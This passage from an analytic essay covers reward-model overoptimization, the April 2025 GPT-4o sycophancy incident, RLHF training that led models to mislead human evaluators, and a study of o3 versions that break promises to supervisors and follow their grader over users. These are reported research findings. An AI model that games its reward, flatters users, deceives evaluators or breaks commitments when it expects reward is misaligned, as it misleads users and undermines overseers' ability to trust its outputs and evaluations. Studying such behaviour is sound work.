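Lambert and colleagues, who see reward models only as targets for optimization, mention that some behavioural economists have similar doubts. These economists treat preferences as a convenient way to summarize people's dispositions, duties and social norms, not as things people have.

Duede (2023) argues in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that deep networks represent their targets, because their inputs and outputs stand for things in the world, such as a person's height. But nobody has good grounds for saying what most of a network's weights stand for, so Duede classes deep networks with highly idealized models like the lattice gas, whose particles hop around a grid.

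Duede's argument works well for a network that predicts height, but a reward model's output is meant to represent how good an answer is, and people disagree about whether any such quantity exists. The difference between two scores does represent a measurable quantity, the chance that a labeller from a particular pool will choose one answer over the other. Modelling that chance is a much less ambitious goal than modelling human values, but the chance exists even if many of the labellers decide on the spot.

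### From describing choices to giving advice

Training a policy on a model of labellers' choices turns a description of what people chose into advice about what the policy should write. Beck and Jahn (2020), in *Normative Models and Their Success*, argue that the idealizations in models used for advice can't be justified in the obvious way. Their main example is expected utility theory, which economists use both to predict decisions and to recommend them. It assumes, among other things, that people can rank any two options and that their preferences are infinitely fine-grained. These assumptions are false of real people, who usually have no reason to make them true.

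Whether such assumptions can be defended as close enough to the truth depends on the model's purpose. An engineer can check the ideal gas law's predictions against a gauge. To check a model's advice the same way, someone would already need to know the right advice, and so wouldn't need the model.

Beck and Jahn propose instead that people can trust such a model if it reproduces many verdicts that they have independent reason to accept. The model can then extend the pattern in those verdicts to cases where people are unsure. Beck and Jahn admit that this gives only a weak reason to follow the model, and no reason at all without a substantial number of justified verdicts. They report that the philosopher Mark Colyvan sees little difference between the two uses of models in how idealizations can be justified, which would make a separate defence unnecessary.

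Beck and Jahn don't discuss reward models, but their account fits them well. Labels correspond to accepted verdicts, and the reward model extends their pattern to outputs that nobody has judged. Non-attitudes are a serious problem on this account, because nobody has reason to accept a score of 100 for a greeting that the same person also scored 10. Beck and Jahn also leave open what to do when two models reproduce the same verdicts but conflict on a new case, and policy training constantly produces new cases.

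A developer might reply that a useful model needs only a stable pattern. Potochnik says something similar about the ideal gas law, and insurers price car policies without knowing why any particular driver will crash. The results for the app prompts support this reply. Many individuals gave erratic ratings, but the average rating hardly changed when the prompts were reworded, and a reward model could learn that average.

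The reply works for predicting ratings, but for optimization the pattern in the ratings must also track what the developer cares about, and keep tracking it after the policy changes what it writes. The 15-point gap between the reactor prompts may be just as stable a pattern, if people reliably react to alarming words. If labellers judge a chatbot's answers in the same way, a policy trained on their ratings could learn to avoid the words and keep the dangerous content. Before training, a developer can at least reword a sample of answers without changing their content and check whether the average rating changes.

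## Gold and proxy reward models: measuring where optimization goes wrong

To find where optimizing a reward model stops helping, researchers need the true reward of a policy's outputs at many stages of optimization. Paying people to judge all these outputs is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a second reward model instead. A true reward certainly exists in their experiment, because this second model computes it.

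This gold reward model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and came from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the winner. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

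The proxies are deliberately smaller than the gold model. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the difference in size imitates the real situation, where human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

### Picking the best of n answers

Gao and colleagues optimized some policies with reinforcement learning and others with a simpler method called best-of-n. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the proxy scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's weights stay the same, but the answers that come out are different, so we can still calculate a KL divergence from the original policy:

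KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranking every answer the policy could write by its score. Let u be the fraction of answers that a given answer beats. For a single sampled answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers is n·u^(n−1) times as likely to have a particular u, because any of the n could be the best and the other n − 1 must then score lower. The logarithm of that ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. Among winning answers, log u averages −1/n, so this logarithm averages log n − (n − 1)/n.

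The divergence grows very slowly with n, from 1.4 nats at n = 10 to 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. If a policy has just two equally likely answers, always choosing the better one gives a divergence of 0.69 nats, and the divergence cannot exceed that for any n. The formula is nearly exact when the policy is unlikely to write the same answer twice.

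One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters scored highest.

| n | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer was a sponge, but wrong answers with higher proxy scores replaced it as the number of candidates grew. Results for a single question like this are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only when scores are averaged over many questions.

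### Formulas for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the gold reward if distance is the square root of the KL divergence, which they call d. With the starting policy's reward set to 0, the gold reward R is

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how quickly the gold reward rises early on, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Gao and colleagues link α to the regressional variant of Goodhart's law and β mostly to the extremal variant.

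The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold reward is α²/4β. (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the maximum reward.) The gain disappears at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's distance and therefore four times its KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gold reward under best-of-n then peaks at 1.25, when d = 2.5 (6.25 nats). Reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers per prompt, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. A developer who uses best-of-n with modest values of n may therefore never see the gold reward fall. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports no fall up to n = 256 (about 4.5 nats).

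Larger proxies had a smaller β, and β changed smoothly enough with size for the team to predict the peak gold reward for different sizes. Proxies of every size did hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from optimization than a smaller one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not improve the gold reward at any given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

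They also used the formula to estimate what developers gain by collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model as the policy changes. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up across rounds, dividing the training into k rounds raises the final gold reward by βd log k. They did not test this prediction, and it can't hold for arbitrarily large k.

The best-of-n formula is better supported than the reinforcement learning formula. The team chose it after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment to n = 60,000 and found that it still fitted. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after trying several others, and it can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train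 on comparisons without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for the gold reward. But a quadratic in d, the same form as the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. Both formulas were fitted to data, and nobody has derived them from a theory of how reward models fail.

### How much a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly in proportion to

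√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Whichever of log M and K is smaller holds back the gain.

This result follows from a simplified world in which every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the responses is relevant, and whoever picks the pairs to compare doesn't know the rewards.

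The limit set by K follows from a standard inequality in information theory. A policy that ignores the rewards earns the average reward, and for any positive number t, a policy within K nats of it can exceed that average by at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is tightest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A divergence of 2 nats therefore allows a gain of at most 2σ, and doubling that limit takes 8 nats.

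The number of comparisons, M, also limits how much the policy can gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Choosing any other response gains nothing on average, because the comparisons contain no information about it. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of the 2pM. The largest of N draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average, and the exact bound on the policy's average gain is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

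To show that a policy can come close to these limits, the proof compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which takes about M comparisons and ranks all the responses. A policy that picks the highest-ranked relevant response gets within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound when both M and K are large. The same result holds if the labels contain Bradley–Terry mistakes, because the mistakes average out over the many comparisons per response.

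The researchers then tested the effect of M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They built 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. For each trained proxy, they took 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n.

For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. Returns diminish steeply under this law. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M only from 2.53 to 3.55. Doubling it from 2.53 would take about 130 billion comparisons.

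A line in log M fit almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation. When Aouad and colleagues added Bradley–Terry mistakes, which changed about a third of the labels, log M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy, explaining 95.4% of the variation compared with 95.1% for √log M. With clean labels, √log M fit significantly better for the two larger proxies. The difference matters for extrapolation. If both lines passed through the results at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a thousandfold increase beyond that would add 0.85 times the earlier improvement under √log M and 1.11 times under log M.

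Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may come from this greater variety, and a developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less.

The theory also doesn't explain why gold reward falls. Its ideal proxy scores each response at its expected gold reward, given all the comparisons. Proxy and gold reward are therefore equal on average for any policy trained on it, so gold reward levels off once the comparisons provide no more information. Gold reward can fall only if the network's scores differ from those expectations. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM), because beyond that a policy risks overoptimization. This advice is sensible but hard to turn into a number, because nobody knows p for real prompts. With 300,000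 comparisons, log(pM) is 8.0 nats if one response in a hundred is relevant and 3.4 nats if one in ten thousand is.

The bell curve is an idealization. The distribution of gold scores was skewed for each of the four prompts the researchers examined, yet the law fitted the overall results well. They leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work.

### Large errors at a small distance

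In that theory, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in either reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this guarantee fails if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a familiar example.

Suppose an output's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for any t above 1. A policy could keep its original behaviour almost all the time but produce outputs with errors above t with probability 1/t.

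| t | Chance of an error above t, before | After | KL divergence | Rise in average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.082 nats | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 nats | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 nats | 1.5 |

The proxy reward rises by the same amount each time, while the divergence shrinks towards zero. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.0017 nats could raise their average by at most 0.06. Provided the true reward isn't heavy-tailed too, it barely changes, because the policy almost always writes what it would have written anyway. Someone could use larger values to construct a policy with any proxy reward, but almost no KL divergence and almost no gain in true reward.

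This theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence. They also prove that if errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the true reward without limit. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting the Rényi divergence, a measure related to the KL divergence, prevents unlimited proxy reward.

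Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and found little sign of them. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for strings of tokens with extreme scores. Using the best string they found 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. There are more than 10^2000 possible strings, so their search may have missed some with more extreme scores.

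If errors are usually light-tailed, the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues saw needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors weren't independent of the true reward, though they can't rule out heavy tails in the models that Gao and colleagues used. In their example of how dependence can do harm, a proxy scores very good and very bad outputs exactly but makes large, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero on middling ones. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, but the highest scores go to middling outputs with large positive errors. A developer who selects hard enough for a high score therefore ends up with outputs of average quality.

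### KL divergence as a range of validity

The curves resemble a range of validity, although nobody in this work calls them that. The peak marks how far a policy can move before more optimization does harm, and the researchers located it by measurement.

As with the ideal gas law, the range over which a proxy reward model is accurate enough depends on its use. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually grow roughly in proportion to d. If the proxy score is αd, the gold reward in best-of-n falls short of it by a fraction βd/α, which is half at the gold reward's peak. A developer who wants only to improve the policy can optimize up to that peak. One who wants the score to predict the gold reward to within 10% has to stop at a fifth of that distance, or a twenty-fifth of the KL divergence. With the earlier values of α and β, that is 0.25 nats instead of 6.25, which is only enough to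 choose the better of two answers.

The successful prediction from 5.9 to 10 nats is good evidence that such a range can extend beyond the data used to fit it. But that test used one optimization method throughout, and the range doesn't carry over to another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare the two. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without adding error, while a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour. KL divergence isn't tied to the cause of a reward model's errors in the way that a gas's density is tied to the cause of the ideal gas law's errors.

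In *CRITICHACK*, for example, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several, using a reward model that scores camera images of each attempt. The simulator recorded what actually happened, so the experiment needed no gold model.

| Reward used in training | Change in successes | Change in wrong drawers opened |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
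| Simulator's record of success | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The second column counts only attempts that failed to open the middle drawer. The small increase in the bottom row could be chance. Policies trained on the flawed reward had about the same KL divergence from the starting policy as policies trained on rewards that didn't cause the problem. A developer watching the success rate would have seen it rise and might have concluded that the policy was still within the safe range. On a physical robot, the policies trained on the learned reward opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's record.

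Luo and colleagues trace the problem to the way the reward model scores failures. Optimization makes an outcome more common if it scores above the outcomes it can replace. Most failed attempts achieve little and score badly, but opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores better. They could therefore look for this problem in the starting policy's behaviour before any training. In a second task, stacking cubes, they predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. Training raised the share of wrong cubes stacked from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't raise it in the other two. Their prediction is closer to the engineer's position than any limit in nats is, because it rests on knowing what causes the error.

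### When the gold standard is also a model

The curves from Gao and colleagues and from Aouad and colleagues measure how far one network departs from another. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the gap between the labels people give and what they want. Their riddle shows that a gold model can also misjudge answers. The gold model scored the correct answer, "sponge," at 0.48 and scored "pothole," which was found by searching through 30,000 answers, at 0.55.

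A gold model can also make the same mistakes as the proxies. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a gold model and proxies from the same family of language models, and acknowledges that some of its measured gains could reflect agreement with the gold model's parent model instead of human preference. Shared mistakes would make the gold reward peak later than the true reward, so a developer who relied on the curve would optimize for too long. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by using a gold model and proxies from different families. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* averages two gold models whose scores correlated at 0.925 on a set of reference outputs, but this agreement doesn't rule out mistakes that both models share.

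Researchers accept these problems because human judgment is slow and expensive. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies used synthetic set-ups for this reason. Its own more realistic test still used a model, GPT-4o, in place of people.

Stiennon and colleagues tested the effect of optimization on human preference directly. They trained summarizing policies with stronger and weaker KL penalties and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until higher reward model scores corresponded to lower human preference. The rise and fall therefore isn't a product of replacing people with a network. The experiment used an early version of their reward model and only a handful of policies, so the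 shape of the curve is more reliable than the position of its peak.

Human judges also make systematic errors, which training can exploit. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested how well people judged computer programs and answers to questions. After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the outputs, but the outputs weren't necessarily more correct, and evaluators accepted wrong ones substantially more often. Training on a better reward improved correctness, and the policy misled people far less often. Human approval can therefore keep rising after the quality people care about has stopped improving, so a curve based on approval would place the peak in quality too late.

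When an answer key exists, researchers don't need gold models or human judges. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained policies on competition mathematics using reward models that score each step of a solution. The policies reached rewards above 0.9 out of 1 while getting fewer than 4% of the answers right. About 43% of the increase in reward came from stylistic shortcuts. Developers can catch this failure by checking the answers, but they have no answer key for qualities such as tone.

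## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: acting on a model changes its target

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using each week. By Sunday the company could see that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

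The company published a short account on Tuesday, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one that Friday, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI trains these models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

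OpenAI could know all this, but its explanation of the flattery, which it called an early assessment, is more tentative. It believes that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither account gives the weights of the signals or reports the obvious test, which would be to retrain the model without the thumbs data.

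An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 on the primary signal and 0 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0 and 2. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer totals 1 − w and the flattering one 2w, so the flattering answer wins once w exceeds a third. Raising w from 0 to 0.2 leaves the candid answer ahead, 0.8 to 0.4. Raising w by another 0.2 puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.8 to 0.6.

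### Why the tests looked good

Before a launch, OpenAI runs a new model on fixed sets of test questions, which it calls offline evaluations, and tries it on a small number of users. In April the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. The company gave the users' response more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the update, which it later said was the wrong decision.

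The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just added to the reward. A policy trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. OpenAI says only that the trial lacked the right signals, so this explanation is an inference. The engineer with the gas cylinder could trust the pressure gauge because it didn't depend on the ideal gas law. The closest equivalent OpenAI had was the judgment of its expert testers, which it overruled.

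OpenAI promised to give such testers more weight. It said it would block launches over problems of personality, reliability or deception even when user trials went well, test for sycophancy before each release, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also planned to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight in the feedback it used. That would correct one false assumption, that people's first reaction to an answer lasts, but satisfied users can still be wrong about whether the advice was good.

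### A misused signal, new inputs or a changed target

OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This makes ratings useful for finding faults, but a thumbs-up doesn't show that an answer has none, since people may approve of an answer because it agrees with them. In Parker's terms, the ratings were adequate for finding faults, but OpenAI used them for a different purpose.

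A change in what people asked ChatGPT may explain why the flattery mattered so much, but it can't have triggered the flattery, which appeared within days of the update. The change took place over about a year, as people began asking for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had not seen as much before. Approval is probably weaker evidence about such advice than about a spreadsheet formula, because users soon find out whether a formula works but may not find out for years whether advice about leaving a partner was good.

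Optimization could have changed the target in either of two ways. Users' standards might have changed if daily flattery led them to expect it. The accounts contain no evidence of this, and four days is a short time for it to happen. Or users' standards might have stayed the same while their approval became a less reliable sign of quality, because the policy now won approval by agreeing with them. This second explanation is an example of Goodhart's law, and it fits the incident better. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and ended up with answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". On this reading, relying too heavily on user approval broke its link to quality, though OpenAI published no measurements of that link before and after the update.

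### When training makes people worse judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had tried to measure a similar link. They trained two language models of 7 billion parameters, which are now old, and paid people to judge the output. Thirty-five evaluators read a model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long story, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers already knew which outputs were correct.

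| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the top row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance, though they used the full three minutes both times.

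In the programming task, for example, passing a few simple tests was a fair sign of a correct program until training selected for it. To imitate evaluators, who mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests available. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterward, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, which the policy had never seen. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied even more on their tests.

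Later work has undermined the question-answering results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut each story to fit a 482-token limit, though the average story had about 5,000 tokens. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text wasn't enough to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, so training could do little except make the arguments more persuasive.

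Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using whole stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the proxy reward rose. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. The cuts therefore explain why the policy learned so little, but the slight fall in accuracy when they reran the original code must also have depended on the older model or other details.

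Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They said that popular training software often truncates text, and that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate reviewers with no time to check a long document. That is reasonable to study, but their paper had presented the set-up as standard practice and hadn't mentioned either restriction.

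The figures for questions therefore don't show how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. The programming result is more reliable, although the code cut off about a third of the programming problems. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect, but they didn't repeat the tests with people. They also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial products trained on users' feedback. They distinguish this feedback from the judgments of paid labellers, and the thumbs signal in GPT-4o came from users.

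### Policies that model their grader

A policy can become more flattering without having any beliefs about who is judging it. In a toy example from *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a trait that tended to accompany quality also became more common. If some of GPT-4o's answers already flattered people, and those answers tended to get thumbs-ups, training would have made flattery more common in much the same way.

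A policy might also learn what its grader rewards and act on that knowledge. When the grader rewards what the developers want, ordinary tests can't distinguish such a policy from one that does what its developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that its grader preferred one style of code and its users another, and the other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes its grader prefers, the researchers call the model reward-seeking.

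The documents gave the grader and the users opposite preferences because a model that learns only what its grader likes may assume that users like it too. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt because a model might take them as a sign that it was being tested.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions increasingly favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two of those three. If later versions had only become better at absorbing the documents, those results should have grown too.

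In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. Some documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while others said the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
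|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gaps are more informative than the rates themselves. The late version broke its promise almost as often before it saw any documents as it did once it believed the grader rewarded finishing, so that belief hardly changed its behaviour. The opposite belief nearly stopped the promise-breaking. Both sets of documents made the early version more honest, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. A test about falsifying reports also showed a small gap for the early version and a large one for the late version.

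Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks it showed a model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. Two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests also followed the grader more than the original models did. For one of them, the average gap on a matter of coding style rose from 33 to 86 points.

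This is good evidence about o3, but it comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the LessWrong user vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after similar training, and found no effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model could mean either that it isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't work. The grader in their documents was a program that scores code, so applying the result to reward models trained on human judgments requires a further inference.

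### The public in the Lucas critique

None of these researchers mentions the Lucas critique, but the comparison is close, because a reward-seeking policy responds to what it expects from its grader much as the public responds to what it expects from the government. Suppose a developer tests the late version of o3 while the model believes that its grader rewards honesty. The model breaks 9% of its promises, and the developer concludes that it is mostly honest. If the model later believes that the grader rewards only finished tasks, it could break 87% of them. More tests under the old belief would measure the 9% rate more precisely but would not show that it could rise this much.

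The analogy with Lucas's critique applies to the developer's tests of the policy, but not to the reward model, which is meant to represent people's judgments. A policy that learns what its grader rewards changes which outputs people see, and so how much can be inferred from their approval, but it doesn't change what they value. Users would be a closer match to Lucas's public, since they might come to expect flattery or learn to discount praise from a chatbot.

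Lucas's remedy was to predict behaviour from something that stays fixed. How strongly a reward-seeking policy follows its grader is the natural candidate, but it can change with training, so a developer would have to remeasure it after every round. Further training raised the gap in promise-breaking from 16 points to 78.

A reward-seeking policy that has learned its grading rule would be predictable, like Lucas's public under a rule it understands, but it would predictably exploit any difference between the rule and what the developers want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that updating the grader as the policy changes may not solve this, because the two can converge on shared blind spots.

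Nothing in OpenAI's accounts shows that GPT-4o was modelling its judges, and selection for answers that people liked is enough to explain the flattery. In a LessWrong discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers said that the method could probably be used to study sycophancy, but that they hadn't tried it. The cause of the flattery affects how to fix it. If selection alone made a model flatter people, developers can correct the reward and retrain it. If the model flatters people because it believes its grader likes flattery, the same retraining might only teach it where graders penalize flattery. It could then pass a sycophancy test and still flatter users elsewhere.

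## Ensembles of reward models: when agreement is evidence

A policy trained against one reward model can exploit any mistake in that model. A common defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that if one scores a bad answer too highly, the others won't. Scientists reason in a similar way when they trust a result because several models with different false assumptions all predict it. Both approaches work only if the models make different mistakes.

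### Independent lies

A biologist with one simplified model can't tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) therefore recommended treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and called a result that all the models reach a robust theorem.

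One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. Three models supported this claim. The first allowed only a few distinct environments, and the second allowed a continuous range. Both ignored genetics, so Levins added a third that followed two variants of a gene.

Levins also described a case in which agreement between models is weak evidence. A standard equation for the growth of a population x is rx(K − x)/K, where r is the breeding rate and K is the number that the environment can support. It implies that faster breeding leads to a smaller average population, and so does a quite different model of predators and prey. But Levins found that both results arise because a high r also makes an overgrown population crash faster, which biologists never intended r to represent. The result reverses if outside predators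 remove a fixed fraction p of the population, which then settles at K(1 − p/r). With K at 1,000 and p at 0.1, the population settles at 500 when r is 0.2 and at 800 when r is 0.5.

Orzack and Sober (1993) objected to the whole method in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*. If we knew that one of the models was true, any result they all shared would have to be true. But if every model is false, it is unclear why their agreement should count as evidence. Comparing models also looks like an attempt to confirm a claim about the world without any new observations.

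Michael Weisberg conceded part of this in 2006. On his account, a robust theorem is a conditional claim that, other things being equal, a system with a certain causal structure will behave in a certain way. Comparing models supports the conditional, but only observation can show that a real population has that structure. *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* reports that Weisberg gives robustness a role in confirmation only alongside other evidence. It also reports that Parker, in a 2011 paper on climate models, concluded that agreement alone doesn't justify much more confidence in a prediction. Climate models share many equations and simplifications, so they could all be wrong in the same way.

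Orzack and Sober are right that agreement among false models proves nothing, but it is evidence for a result to the extent that the models would have been unlikely to agree if the result were false. That depends on how independent their errors are, which researchers can sometimes measure.

### How correlation undoes the benefit

Suppose five models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10% of the time. They all copy one answer on some fraction of the questions and answer independently on the rest. That fraction is the correlation between any two models' errors.

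| Correlation | Majority is wrong | All five are wrong | Chance of error when all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86% | 0.001% | 0.0017% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.4 | 4.5% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the errors are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong about one time in 59,000. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, it is wrong about one time in 19. Adding models hardly helps, because even the majority of a thousand such models would be wrong 4% of the time.

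The same thing happens when models give scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for the error in the average score of J models:

variance of the average error = σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

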